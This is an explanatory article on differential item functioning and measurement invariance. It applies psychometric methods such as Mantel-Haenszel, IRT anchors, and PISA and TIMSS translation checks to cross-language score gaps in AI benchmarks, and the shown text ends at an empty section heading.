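# What differential item functioning teaches about score gaps between languages in AI evaluation

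## What can a score gap between two languages consist of?

A test question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when it is harder for one group than for another even among people of equal ability. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of abilities and attitudes, developed methods for finding such questions during disputes over whether aptitude and licensing tests were fair to women and ethnic minorities. They later applied these methods to tests that exist in several languages. Developers of large language models now face a similar problem when they translate a set of English questions and find that a model scores lower in some languages than in others.

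### Three accounts of the same gap

Suppose a model scores 80% on a 100-question test in English and 68% on the Swahili version. English is the reference language, the baseline for the gap, and Swahili is the target language. An item is one question together with its answer key or scoring guide. The test-taker is whoever answers the items, here the model. The grader scores the answers and can be a person, a script that matches answers against the key, or another AI model. All 100 items call for a constructed response, meaning that the test-taker writes an answer instead of choosing one from a list, so grading takes some judgment.

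The model may simply do worse in Swahili. For example, it might get 80 items right in English and 68 in Swahili, even though the items mean the same thing in both languages and the grader makes no mistakes.

The translation may also have altered the items. Suppose 15 of the Swahili items no longer match their answer key because the translator dropped a "not" or turned "round" into "round up". A model that is equally good in Swahili and English would be marked correct on 80% of the 85 sound items, which is 68, and on none of the other 15.

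Or the grader may make more mistakes in Swahili. If the model gives 80 correct answers and the grader rejects 15% of them because it misreads an inflected form or an unfamiliar way of writing numbers, the score is again 68.

The gap can also come from any mixture of the three, and no one can determine the mixture from the two percentages. If the translator or the grader produced the gap, a developer who collects more Swahili training data to close it will have wasted the effort.

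All three occurred together in the Multilingual Grade School Math benchmark (MGSM), which consists of 250 English word problems and professional translations of them into ten languages. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, gave it to eleven models. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and only 80.0% in French, which is odd for a language with so much training data. Part of the trouble was the grader, a short script that deleted commas and treated every full stop as a decimal point, so that a correct French "2.000" (two thousand) became 2. Part of it was the items. In German, for instance, a question about how many girls were not in the girl scouts had become a question about how many were. The researchers then repaired the script and the items, separately and together:

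| Model and target language | Original | New script only | Corrected items only | Both | English, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 98.4 | 97.6 → 99.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2 | 86.4 | 44.0 | 91.2 | 98.4 → 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Bengali | 90.4 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 98.8 | 97.6 → 99.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b, Swahili | 75.6 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 81.2 | 97.6 → 99.6 |

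GPT-5's French gap shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2 points, which is three questions. Most of Gemma's very large Bengali gap arose because the evaluation script could not handle Bengali numerals. But after both repairs, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, still scored 18.4 points lower in Swahili than in English, down from 22. Most of that remaining gap is probably a real weakness.

The Gemini row shows that a gap does not always split into shares that add up. Each repair alone gained 1.2 points, but the two together gained 8.4. This is probably because some items had both faults, and fixing only one of them did not gain the point.

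The final gaps may be too small because of how suspect items were found and fixed. Peter and his co-workers flagged items that most of the strong models got wrong, had Gemini retranslate them, and repeated the process or reworded the question until models could solve them. Under this procedure, an item that was truly harder for models in French would have looked like a translation fault and been sent back for rewording. Still, a missing "not" is clearly an error, and the script's mistakes do not depend on the procedure.

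### Equal scores can hide unequal behavior

Faults can also cancel each other out. If the model answers only 70 of 100 questions correctly in Swahili, and the grader, whose Swahili is poor, accepts a third of the 30 wrong answers, the score is 80%, the same as in English, so nobody looks for a problem.

Borsboom (2006), in *When Does Measurement Invariance Matter?*, describes a real case in which biases in different items cancelled out. Five research teams analyzed the same answers by English- and Spanish-speaking patients to the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of cognitive functioning. All five flagged the same four of its 21 items. Naming the season, the state and the city was easier for English speakers, and repeating a phrase after the interviewer was easier for Spanish speakers. Over the whole test, these effects and smaller ones balanced out almost perfectly, so the total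 score was nearly unbiased. Borsboom points out that deleting the items with the largest effects could therefore have made the total more biased.

### Two school surveys and a new kind of grader

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) measures how well 15-year-olds can apply what they have learned to real-world problems. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs it every three or four years. In the 2025 round, more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took tests in science, mathematics, reading and computational problem solving (OECD, 2026).

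TIMSS, the Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study, has tested fourth- and eighth-graders every four years since 1995. IEA, a cooperative of national research institutions and government agencies, runs the study. Its *TIMSS 2023 International Results in Mathematics and Science* covers 64 countries. Like PISA, TIMSS compares countries by the scores of students who took the test in different languages, so a clumsy translation or lenient grading by a national team could change a country's rank.

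An AI grader is either a language model prompted to score answers (LLM-as-a-judge) or a reward model, which is trained to produce scores. Evaluators use AI graders when answers vary too much for a script to score. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tested what models know about English and Kiswahili (Swahili). Three models from different companies judged each short answer, and the majority verdict counted. All three agreed on 97.0% of the Kiswahili answers.

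Such agreement does not protect against a bad answer key. The judges had instructions to accept no synonyms, and while developing the test the team noticed that many models kept giving valid answers that were missing from the key. A native speaker who reviewed the Kiswahili items mainly added more such answers, while the English reviewer corrected little besides the topic labels. An incomplete key is a fault of the item by the definition above, though in the results it looks the same as a harsh grader. Here the fault was mostly in the Kiswahili version, and it would have widened the gap if left uncorrected. Whether AI graders treat languages differently is a separate empirical question.

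### Ability and difficulty on one scale

A percentage mixes up how good the test-taker is with how hard the items are. Item response theory (IRT) gives each its own number. Ability is the test-taker's level on whatever the test measures, and difficulty is how hard the item is. In the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, these two numbers determine the chance of a correct answer:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

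Ability and difficulty lie on the same scale. Its unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%.

For simplicity, suppose that all the English items in the example have difficulty 0 and that the model has ability 1.39. Then exp(−1.39) is about 0.25, and the chance of success is 1/1.25, or 80%. The Swahili figure of 68% could result from lowering the ability to 0.75 and leaving the items alone, or from leaving the ability at 1.39 and raising the difficulty to 0.64. The formula contains only the difference between ability and difficulty, so an overall score cannot show whether the model is weaker in Swahili or the items are harder. The formula also has no term for the grader, so a grader who is too strict in Swahili will show up as higher difficulty or lower ability, depending on how one fits the formula to the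 data.

Going further requires many test-takers and a separate analysis of each item. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) used more than 100 language models as test-takers and fitted the Rasch model to their answers in each language, which gave every item one difficulty in English and another in, say, Swahili. They also fitted a two-parameter version, which multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty by the item's discrimination, a number for how sharply the item separates strong from weak test-takers. At a discrimination of 1, a test-taker one logit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and one a logit below succeeds 27% of the time. At a discrimination of 2, the figures are 88% and 12%. Translation can also remove most of an item's discrimination, for example if the Swahili wording is so muddled that strong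 and weak models alike have to guess.

### What DIF is, and why it is not yet bias

More exactly, an item shows DIF between two languages if the probability of a correct answer differs between them at the same ability. In the Rasch model, such an item has two difficulties, one per language. Impact, by contrast, is a real difference in ability between the groups. Some psychometricians use "item impact" more narrowly, for a difference on one item that results from such a difference in ability. If the 12 points in the example are all impact, the Swahili items are as good as the English ones and the model has lower ability in Swahili.

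In school testing, the groups consist of different people. A single language model can take both versions of a test, so the "group" is the language it works in, and its ability may differ between Swahili and English.

Measurement invariance is the general condition that DIF violates. The standard definition is Meredith's, from 1993, which Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, restate in the course of an argument against using human tests on AI. A score X is measurement invariant if

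F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every true level y and every group g. Here ξ (xi) is the quantity that the test should measure, and F is the distribution of scores. In words: once one knows a test-taker's true level, learning the group adds nothing to one's prediction of the score. For a right-or-wrong item this reduces to equal chances of success at equal ability. For items with several score points the condition demands more than equal averages, because it concerns the whole distribution. A grader who is erratic in Swahili, too generous as often as too harsh, violates it even if the mean score comes out right.

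Without invariance, we cannot conclude from a difference in raw scores that two groups differ in ability. But a violation of invariance does not by itself show that the test is biased. Zumbo (2007), in *Three Generations of DIF Analyses*, recounts that psychometricians replaced the term "item bias" with "differential item functioning" (DIF), partly because the old term had become politically charged and partly to keep the statistical finding separate from its explanation. In this usage, an item is biased if its DIF comes from some feature of the item that is irrelevant to what the test measures. Calculations on the answers cannot establish this, so someone has to read the item and work out why it shows DIF. This can be hard. Zumbo quotes test developers who could not explain why perfectly reasonable items had large DIF values.

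Items in the mental examination seem to have DIF for different reasons. In the English version, patients are asked to repeat "no ifs, ands, or buts", and in the Spanish version, "no hay peros que valgan". Borsboom considers the translation literally correct but the item practically a different one, because the Spanish phrase is much easier to say. The item about the state also has DIF, but he suspects the reason is that the two groups differed in schooling. If so, a better translation would not help.

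Invariance holds only if the difference between groups is exactly zero, which it hardly ever is, so with enough data a significance test will flag nearly every item. As Borsboom argues, the size of the distortion should be judged relative to the effect of interest. Item faults worth one point would hardly matter in explaining a 12-point gap, but would matter a great deal if the gap were two points.

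### Whether language belongs to what the test measures

Zumbo's definition of bias depends on what is relevant to the test's purpose, which someone has to decide. Psychometricians call the thing a test should measure its construct. In PISA, how far language is part of the construct varies by subject. OECD's *What is PISA?* defines mathematics proficiency as a capacity to reason mathematically and to use mathematics on real-world problems, without mentioning the language of the question. Reading proficiency is a capacity to understand and use texts, so command of the language is a large part of the construct. In the 2025 round, 22 countries and economies also gave some students a test of English as a foreign language, where the language is the whole construct.

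An evaluator of language models faces the same choice. Suppose a model can multiply but gets a problem wrong because it misunderstands the Swahili word for a discount. The wrong answer makes the model's arithmetic look worse than it is, but it accurately reflects how useful the model would be to a shopkeeper who writes to it in Swahili. The 18 points that gpt-oss-20b still lost in Swahili may come largely from misunderstandings like this one or from weaker reasoning in Swahili, and we can't tell which from its MGSM scores.

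Lelièvre and colleagues explicitly chose to test what models know about Kiswahili with questions written in English. One item asks how many consonant sounds the letters d and h stand for together in *fedha* (the answer is one). If the question had been in Kiswahili, a model might have failed because it didn't know the answer or because it didn't understand the question. But English is a favorable setting, so they treat the scores as an upper bound. The scores are also hard to compare across languages because the two tests have different items. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, scored 91.7% on the English test and 51.9% on the Kiswahili one, but some of those 40 points may reflect harder Kiswahili questions.

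Someone who measures usefulness to Swahili speakers includes language in the construct, so they should count the misunderstood discount against the model. They should still exclude errors caused by a "not" that the translator dropped, and correct answers that the grader rejected, because the shopkeeper would not have encountered either problem.

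## How does differential item functioning separate a harder question from a weaker test-taker?

If Swahili-speaking students do worse than English-speaking ones on a mathematics item, the translation may have made the item harder, or these students may know less mathematics. DIF analysis tries to tell which by comparing students with similar total scores. Students who know less mathematics lose points on most items, so matching them with English speakers who have the same total should remove the difference on a typical item. If a difference remains on one item, translation added more difficulty to that item than to the others. Because the method judges each item relative to the others, it can't detect difficulty that translation added equally to all of them.

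### The Mantel-Haenszel procedure

Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published their procedure in 1959 for medical statistics. In 1988 Paul Holland and Dorothy Thayer of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American test developer, adapted it to test items. Suppose that 2,500 students take a test in English and 2,000 others take the Swahili version. The analyst sorts both groups into low, middle and high scorers and counts the right and wrong answers to one item. With invented numbers:

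| Score on the whole test | English, right / wrong | English, % right | Swahili, right / wrong | Swahili, % right | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 / 300 | 40.0 | 250 / 750 | 25.0 | 2.0 |
| Middle | 600 / 400 | 60.0 | 300 / 400 | 42.9 | 2.0 |
| High | 800 / 200 | 80.0 | 200 / 100 | 66.7 | 2.0 |
| Everyone | 1,600 / 900 | 64.0 | 750 / 1,250 | 37.5 | 3.0 |

Among low scorers, the odds of a right answer are 200 to 300 in English (0.67) and 250 to 750 in Swahili (0.33), so the odds ratio is 2. The ratio is also 2 among middle and high scorers. For all scorers combined, it is almost 3, because the Swahili group contains more low scorers.

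Real strata rarely agree this well, so the procedure pools them. In each stratum, one multiplies the right answers in English by the wrong answers in Swahili, and divides by the number of students in the stratum. The sum of these figures goes above the line. The figures below the line come from the wrong answers in English and the right answers in Swahili:

(200·750/1500 + 600·400/1700 + 800·100/1300) / (300·250/1500 + 400·300/1700 + 200·200/1300) = 302.7 / 151.4 = 2.0

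The next step is a significance test, which compares the number of right answers the English speakers gave with the number expected if language made no difference. Of the 1,500 low scorers, 450 (30%) answered correctly, so we would expect about 150 right answers from the 500 English speakers among them, but they gave 200. Over the three strata, the English speakers gave 151 more right answers than expected, which works out to a chi-square statistic of about 106. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

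ETS converts the odds ratio to delta, its own scale of difficulty, by multiplying the natural logarithm of the ratio by −2.35. Here delta is −2.35 × ln 2 = −1.63, and the minus sign means that the item is harder for the target group. ETS then sorts items into three categories by the size of delta, ignoring the sign:

- A (negligible DIF): below 1, or not significantly different from 0.
- B (moderate DIF): everything between A and C.
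- C (large DIF): at least 1.5, and significantly greater than 1.

The cut-offs of 1 and 1.5 correspond to odds ratios of about 1.5 and 1.9. The item in the table belongs in category C, since the 95% confidence interval for the size of its delta runs from about 1.3 to 1.9. Because the rule sets a minimum size, a large sample alone can't push a trivial difference into category C, which addresses Borsboom's worry about significance tests. The exact cut-offs are a convention, though. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, re-examined how strict they should be and how many test-takers the analysis needs.

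### Splitting the raw gap

The same table shows how much of the gap comes from the item. The raw gap is 64 − 37.5 = 26.5 percentage points. Suppose the English speakers had the same mix of scores as the Swahili group, which is 50% low, 35% middle and 15% high. Then 0.50 × 40 + 0.35 × 60 + 0.15 × 80 = 53% of them would have answered correctly. The 15.5 points between 53 and 37.5 come from the item, since they remain when both groups have the same mix of scores. The other 11 points, between 64 and 53, come from the difference in ability.

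If we instead gave the Swahili group the English speakers' mix of scores, the split would be 15.2 and 11.3. The choice of mix matters little here, but it can matter a lot if an item's DIF is much larger for weak students than for strong ones.

Three strata are too few for a serious analysis. The "low" group in Swahili probably contains more very low scorers than the English one, so some of the 15.5 points may come from a difference in ability. With enough students, analysts can reduce this problem by giving each total score its own stratum.

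Students with the same total score can still differ in ability. Wallin and Huang (2026), in their review *Differential Item Functioning*, explain that matching on total scores works under the Rasch model, where the total contains everything that a student's answers reveal about ability. If no item has DIF, students with the same total then have the same chance on each item, whichever group they come from. But if items differ in discrimination, two groups with the same total can differ somewhat in ability, and an item without DIF may appear to have it. Bechger and Maris (2015), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, list simulation studies in which the results of several standard methods, including Mantel-Haenszel, depended on how far apart the groups were in ability. This complicates comparisons between languages, where the gaps can be large.

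### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

The item in the table has uniform DIF, meaning the odds ratio is the same at every level of ability. DIF is non-uniform if the ratio changes with ability, which happens when a translation alters an item's discrimination. Suppose a muddled Swahili wording lowers the discrimination from 2 to 1 but doesn't change the difficulty. The odds ratio is then 2.7 for strong students, one logit above the item's difficulty, and 0.37 for weak students, one logit below it. With equal numbers of strong and weak students, the Mantel-Haenszel ratio is exactly 1, so the analyst would find no DIF even though the item's discrimination has changed.

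Logistic regression can find both kinds. For each item, the analyst fits the equation

ln(odds of a right answer) = β₀ + β₁·score + β₂·group + β₃·score·group

where "group" is 0 for English and 1 for Swahili. The coefficient β₁ reflects the fact that better students do better. If β₃ is zero, β₂ is the uniform DIF, and for the item in the table it would be about −0.69, the logarithm of one half. A β₃ other than zero means that the effect of language depends on the score. In the example of the muddled wording β₃ would be negative, because the odds of success rise less steeply with ability in Swahili.

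An item with non-uniform DIF may still favor the same group at every ability level in the sample because, as Wallin and Huang note, the point where the advantage switches may lie outside that range. They also recommend converting the coefficients into differences in the probability of success. For example, a β₂ of −0.69 lowers a student's chance of success from 50% to 33%, but it lowers a 98% chance only to 96%.

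Analysts can also test items in bundles. The SIBTEST procedure compares the groups' expected scores on a set of items among students with similar scores on the rest of the test. An analyst who suspects a problem with one translator's work could treat all of that translator's items as a bundle, and might find an effect too small to detect in any single item.

### Comparing item parameters

Methods based on item response theory estimate ability with a statistical model instead of using the total score. The analyst estimates each item's parameters separately in the two languages and compares them. A test devised by the psychometrician Frederic Lord divides the difference between the two difficulties by its standard error. If an item has a difficulty of 0.2 in English and 0.9 in Swahili, each with a standard error of 0.15, the result is −0.7/0.21 = −3.3. Values beyond about ±2 are significant.

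The likelihood-ratio test gives a similar result by fitting the model to all the data twice, once with the same item parameters in both languages and once with separate parameters for each. The analyst then checks whether the separate parameters improve the fit by more than chance would.

Another method is to measure the gap between the item's two curves, which give the chance of a right answer at every level of ability. Oshima and Morris (2025), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Raju's Differential Functioning of Items and Tests*, teach two indices that do this, both developed by Nambury Raju. If only the difficulty differs, the area between the curves equals the difference in difficulty, 0.7 in the example. PISA's fit statistic, which *Comparing Weighted RMSD, Weighted MD, Infit, and Outfit Item Fit Statistics* (2025) analyzes mathematically, also summarizes the distance between two curves.

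All these comparisons assume that a difficulty of 0.9 in Swahili is on the same scale as 0.2 in English. Estimating difficulties separately for each language does not guarantee this, because each set of estimates has its own arbitrary zero.

### Three levels of invariance

Researchers who work with questionnaires and factor analysis usually treat the same problem as one of invariance for the whole test. They write a score on item j as

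xⱼ = τⱼ + λⱼξ + error

Here ξ is the ability, the loading λⱼ is how strongly the score depends on it (like discrimination), and the intercept τⱼ is the expected score when ξ is zero (like difficulty with the sign reversed). They then add requirements one at a time:

| Level | What must be the same in both languages | What one can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which ability | The structure of the test, for example whether algebra and geometry are separate abilities |
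| Metric | Also the loadings | Differences and relationships within each language, for example how much students gained in a year |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average ability in the two languages |

Celsius and kelvin thermometers illustrate metric invariance without scalar invariance. A rise of five degrees is the same on both, but a reading of 20 means a different temperature on each. A developer who wants to know whether a new training method helped a model as much in Swahili as in English needs only metric invariance, provided the gains are measured on the ability scale and not in percentage points. To say that the model is worse in Swahili than in English, the developer needs scalar invariance. Uniform DIF violates scalar invariance, and non-uniform DIF violates metric invariance too.

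Many researchers add a strict level, which also requires the errors to have the same variance across languages. If grading in Swahili is erratic but right on average, it violates only this level.

Full scalar invariance is hard to achieve in a translated test. Under partial invariance, the analyst lets the loadings or intercepts of some items differ and uses the remaining items to compare the averages. This can work well, but it requires knowing which items work the same way across languages.

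### Why a uniform shift is invisible

Suppose that every Swahili item is harder than its English original by the same amount, c logits. In the Rasch model, a student of ability θ then answers an item whose English difficulty is b correctly with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − (b + c)))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−((θ − c) − b)))

The left side describes a student of ability θ answering an item made harder by c. The right side describes a student whose ability is lower by c answering the original item. The two probabilities are equal for every item, so both students are equally likely to produce any given pattern of answers. No calculation on the answers can therefore distinguish a uniformly harder test from a uniformly weaker group. Adding more students doesn't help, and neither does adding more items that are harder by the same c.

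Matching fails if the flaw that halved the Swahili students' odds in the earlier table affects every item on the test. The flaw then lowers the Swahili students' totals, so the analyst matches them with weaker English speakers, who have the same odds of getting the item right. The odds ratio is 1, the item falls in category A, and the analyst attributes the whole raw gap to ability. In the original calculation, the analyst could trace 15.5 points of the gap to the item only because the rest of the test did not share its flaw.

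The problem remains when items differ in discrimination. In the two-parameter model, discrimination multiplies the whole difference between ability and difficulty, so c can still move from one to the other. Wallin and Huang show that discrimination has the same problem. If bad translation halves the discrimination of every item, the results look like those of a group of students whose abilities are half as spread out.

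Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, state the limit formally for a model in which items may differ in difficulty between groups but keep their discrimination. Any constant c can be added to one group's average ability without changing the model's predictions, if c times each item's discrimination is subtracted from that item's DIF effect. They cite a theorem that, with at least three items and unlimited data, this constant is the only thing left undetermined. The answers therefore show how items shifted relative to each other but not the shift common to all of them, which may be the most important number for explaining a gap between languages.

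A shift in difficulty can be mistaken for lower ability even when its size varies across items. If half the items become 0.3 logits harder and half become 0.7 logits harder, the average shift of 0.5 can pass for lower ability, and only the 0.2 differences from that average show up as DIF. Psychometricians have known this since at least 1981, when Janice Scheuneman remarked, "What remains to be detected is only the variation across items" (quoted in Bechger, Maris and Verstralen, 2010, *A Different View on DIF*).

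Many translation problems could plausibly affect a whole test. Stilted sentences make every item harder to read, and a grader who is stricter by the same amount on every item produces the same pattern of scores.

### Anchor items

To fix the missing number, the analyst must assume that some items, called anchor items, work alike in both languages. If an anchor has the same difficulty in English and Swahili, any difference in performance on it must come from ability, and the analyst can judge all the other items on the resulting scale. Methods that match on the total score implicitly make this kind of assumption too, because they use the whole test as the anchor.

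A wrong anchor can badly distort estimates of both ability and DIF. Wallin and Huang give an example with five Rasch items, of which three are sound and the other two are 0.6 and 0.8 logits easier for one group. If the analyst anchors on the last item, and so assumes it has no DIF, the group's average ability comes out 0.8 logits too high and the three sound items look 0.8 logits too hard for that group. The model fits exactly as well as before, so the analyst can't detect the mistake from the output. At the middle of the scale, 0.8 logits is the difference between a 50% and a 69% chance of success.

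Analysts usually don't know in advance which items are free of DIF, so many *purify* the anchor. They start with a matching score based on all the items, flag the items that show DIF, remove those from the score, and retest every item using the new score. They repeat this until the set of flagged items stops changing.

Whether purification works depends on how many items are faulty. For example, if two items on a ten-item test are one logit harder in Swahili and the other eight are unchanged, the average shift is 0.2 logits. If the analyst first lines up the two versions by average difficulty, the faulty items appear 0.8 logits too hard and the sound ones 0.2 too easy. After the analyst removes the two worst items and lines up the versions again using the rest, the faulty items correctly appear one logit harder and the others show no DIF.

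If eight items are faulty and two are sound, the average shift is 0.8, so the faulty items look only 0.2 too hard and the sound ones look 0.8 too easy. The analyst removes the two sound items, realigns the test on the eight faulty ones, and finds no DIF among them. The procedure stops there, with the Swahili group's ability estimated a full logit too low.

Bechger and Maris found a less extreme case in real data. They analyzed six items from a test taken by 2,768 Dutch student teachers, 1,257 from vocational education and 1,511 directly from secondary school. Lord's test, one of Raju's measures and the likelihood-ratio test all flagged items 14, 16, 22 and 24. When the researchers removed items 14 and 16 and repeated the analysis, all three methods stopped flagging items 22 and 24 and newly flagged item 3. The students' answers to these items had not changed, so the flags depended on which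 other items were in the analysis. All three methods shared this problem, so their agreement does little to show that the flags were right.

A small set of carefully chosen anchor items places the two groups on a common scale less precisely than a large set would, but it is less likely to include a bad item that could make the scale wrong.

### The charge of circularity

Gregory Camilli raised this difficulty as a general objection in a 1993 chapter, "The case against item bias detection techniques based on internal criteria". DIF methods judge each item against a standard built from the test's own items. If the whole test is unfair to a group, so is the standard, and an item no more unfair than the rest will pass. Bechger and his co-workers treat their worries about anchors as a version of what Camilli called the ipsative, or circular, nature of DIF.

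They illustrate this with an invented arithmetic test taken by pupils finishing primary school and pupils starting secondary school. Item 1 is 365 − 277, item 2 is (4 + 2 × 3) − 7, and item 3 involves adding fractions. Item 1 is half a logit easier than item 2 for the primary pupils but one logit harder for the secondary pupils. The difference in difficulty between items 2 and 3 is the same in both groups.

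An analyst who believes that DIF items are always a minority would use items 2 and 3 as anchors and conclude that item 1 has DIF. But experts on the curriculum might say that item 1, the subtraction, is the only item both groups should find easy, because item 2 requires rules about the order of operations that some primary pupils have not learned. They would then use item 1 as the anchor and conclude that the other two have DIF. Both analyses fit the data equally well, but with a fixed passing score, half of the secondary pupils pass in the first and only about 10% in the second.

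Bechger and Maris conclude that we should stop thinking of DIF as a property of single items. The answers do determine the *relative* difficulty of two items, such as the half logit between items 1 and 2, and whether it differs between groups. They therefore test pairs of items and look for clusters of items whose relative difficulties are the same in both groups. In the earlier report, Bechger and colleagues applied the idea to 15 items from an intelligence test. One group of 12-year-olds had taken it on paper and another on a computer, and the items looked the same in both versions. The relative difficulty of about 22% of the pairs differed significantly between the groups at the 5% level, and the items seemed to fall into three sizeable clusters, any of which could have served as the anchor.

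They see clusters as a sign that the test measures more than one ability. They would rather report a result for each cluster than delete the "bad" items, and they point out that countries' ranks in international surveys such as PISA can depend on the cluster chosen. Reporting by cluster is an honest way to present the data, but it doesn't recover a shift in difficulty common to all items. If translation makes every item harder by the same amount, the difference in difficulty between any two items stays the same, so the test of pairs finds nothing.

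### Are most items sound?

The usual reply to Camilli is that DIF analysis needs only a modest assumption. Chen and colleagues choose the common shift that minimizes the sum of the absolute DIF effects. If all items have the same discrimination, this shift is the median of the effects, so the method gives the right answer whenever more than half of the items have no DIF. In the ten-item test with two faulty items, eight effects are 0 and two are one logit, so the median is correctly 0. The analyst doesn't have to know which items are sound. Unlike purification, the method also provides valid confidence intervals and p-values if its assumption holds.

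The method can work even when fewer than half of the items are sound. If only two of ten items are sound, but four became harder and four became easier, the median is still 0. The method fails when DIF is widespread and mostly in one direction, as in the test with eight faulty items, where the median is one logit. Wallin and Huang list this case among the field's open problems. It is a concern for translated tests because a hasty translation seems more likely to make items harder than easier.

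Chen and colleagues give a partly practical reason for assuming that most items are sound. Test developers want a short list of items that experts can review and then revise or remove, and this is feasible only if most of the test is in order. The assumption seems reasonable for a school test that has been through several rounds of checking, but much less so for a hastily translated benchmark. Bechger and Maris call the idea that DIF items are a minority an opinion that no data can prove right or wrong. They also point out, crediting Norman Verhelst, that it has an odd consequence. The same item could have DIF in a test where few items are like it and none in a test where most are.

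Other methods make different assumptions. Some Bayesian models allow every item a little DIF, as long as the effects cluster around zero. Others require the effects to add up to zero. The data still can't determine the missing number, so each method supplies it by assuming what DIF is usually like.

Evidence from outside the test is a better answer to the charge of circularity, and the curriculum experts in the arithmetic example provided it. For a translated test, bilingual reviewers might pick items with almost nothing to translate, such as a sum written in numerals. These would make better anchors than items that merely remained after purification, although the Bengali numerals in MGSM show that even digits can cause scoring problems.

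An analyst who knew that the two groups were equally able would not need an anchor. Randomly assigning bilingual students to the English or the Swahili version, for example, would make the groups equal on average in mathematics. A uniform shift would then show up as a difference in total scores. However, the difference would also include any weakness these students have in reading Swahili, so the analyst would still have to decide whether reading is part of what the test should measure.

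Where no such evidence exists, Wallin and Huang recommend repeating the analysis with several defensible anchors and reporting how far the results differ. If the Swahili group comes out between 0.5 and 0.7 logits lower with every anchor, the choice of anchor hardly matters, though all the anchors could still share the same fault. If the estimates range from 0 to 0.7, we can't tell from the answers alone whether the groups differ in ability at all.

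## How do PISA and TIMSS keep translated questions comparable?

No analysis of students' answers can detect a shift that all items share, so PISA and TIMSS put much of their effort into the translation before any student takes the test. They then use the answers to look for problems in individual items. The two studies differ in how they treat an item that produces unusual results in one language but has no fault anyone can find, and this choice can change a country's score.

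### From source text to national version

PISA has two source versions, one in English and one in French. cApStAn (2026), the company in charge of linguistic quality control, says its tasks include producing the French version in parallel with the English one. This probably helps even countries that never use the French, because a translator soon notices if an English sentence is ambiguous or depends on an idiom, and the item writers can still change the English at that stage. According to the OECD, the test developers for the 2022 round also assessed how easy the English text would be to translate.

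Each country then has two people translate the items independently, from either source language or from both, and a third person reconciles the two drafts. Independent translators rarely make the same mistake, so if one drops a "not", the drafts will differ and the third person will see it. Double translation gives less protection against problems caused by the language itself. If Swahili had no everyday word for some English term, both translators would have to use a rare word or a long paraphrase, and their drafts might match.

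Next, verifiers appointed and trained by the international contractors compare each national version with the English or French source. The verifiers are native speakers of the language of instruction and know the education system. OECD's *PISA 2025 Technical Standards* (2025) also covers *adaptations*, deliberate departures from the source text, for example to fit local usage. Countries must document every adaptation to a test item, the verifiers check it, and a translation referee reviews the verifiers' recommendations. A country can skip the double translation if it adapts one of the source versions, a common reference version or a verified version from another country. A Spanish-speaking country, for instance, might adapt a neighbor's verified version.

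For PISA 2006, verifiers checked 77 national versions in 42 languages, as Aletta Grisay and colleagues reported in 2007. For PISA 2025, cApStAn verified over 24 million words in 52 languages. But the 2025 standards require verification only for languages in which more than 10% of a country's target population takes the test, so students from a small linguistic minority may get a version that no outside verifier has checked.

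Countries also try out the items on a smaller sample of students about a year before the main survey. The standards call for 200 responses per item in a country's largest language, and 100 in any other language that at least 5% of the target population uses. With 100 responses to an item that half the students get right, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. A sample of that size is enough to catch a missing "not" in a translation, but too small to catch a word that is slightly too difficult.

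For the 2029 round, cApStAn plans to add an automated translation in each language to the double-translation design and to collect data on how useful the translation teams find it. Double translation is valuable because the drafts are independent. If human translators start from the machine's text, they may keep its mistakes, and reconciliation will be less likely to expose them.

### How TIMSS looks for translation errors in the answers

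In TIMSS, too, national teams translate the items and external verifiers check the result. TIMSS (2024) is especially strict about trend items, which it reuses from earlier rounds to measure change over time. A country that has changed the wording of a trend item must restore the old wording, unless the old version had a major error such as missing text. If it did, the item may no longer count as a trend item for that country.

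After the test, analysts review every item in every country. Foy, Martin and colleagues, in *Reviewing the TIMSS 2015 Achievement Item Statistics*, describe the procedure for a round with 432 eighth-grade items. A computer program flags an item in a country if, among other things:

- fewer than 25% of students got a multiple-choice item right, or more than 95% got any item right;
- the correlation between success on the item and the total score is below 0.10;
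- a wrong option correlates positively with the total score;
- the item's Rasch difficulty is unusually high or low compared with the international average.

The flag for wrong options is well suited to catching translation errors. If a mistranslation makes option C defensible as well as the intended answer B, strong students will often choose C, and the correlation between choosing C and the total score may turn positive.

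To find items that are unusually hard or easy in one country, analysts subtract the country's Rasch difficulty from the international average and put a confidence interval around the result:

(international average difficulty − difficulty in the country) ± standard error × z

The value of z depends on the number of countries, because with many comparisons some large differences will arise by chance. With 50 countries, z is about 3.29 instead of the usual 1.96. If an item has a difficulty of 0.3 logits internationally and 1.1 in one country, with a standard error of 0.12, the interval runs from −1.19 to −0.41. This interval excludes zero, so the item is harder in that country than expected from its students' performance on the other items.

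Before the comparison, analysts set the average item difficulty within each country to zero, so this check can't detect a shift that all items share.

A trend item is also checked again if its difficulty in a country has changed by more than 2 logits since the previous round. This limit is generous, because the share of students answering an item correctly could fall from 50% to 12% without exceeding it.

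Foy and colleagues explain that when an item is flagged, staff check the country's translation records and printed booklets for a flaw, and remove the item from that country's data only if necessary. By the 2023 round, according to TIMSS's *Reviewing the Achievement Data* (2025), they could remove an item for a single language. If an error affects only the French version in a country that tests in French and German, the German-speaking students keep their results on the item.

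### How PISA puts 116 groups on one scale

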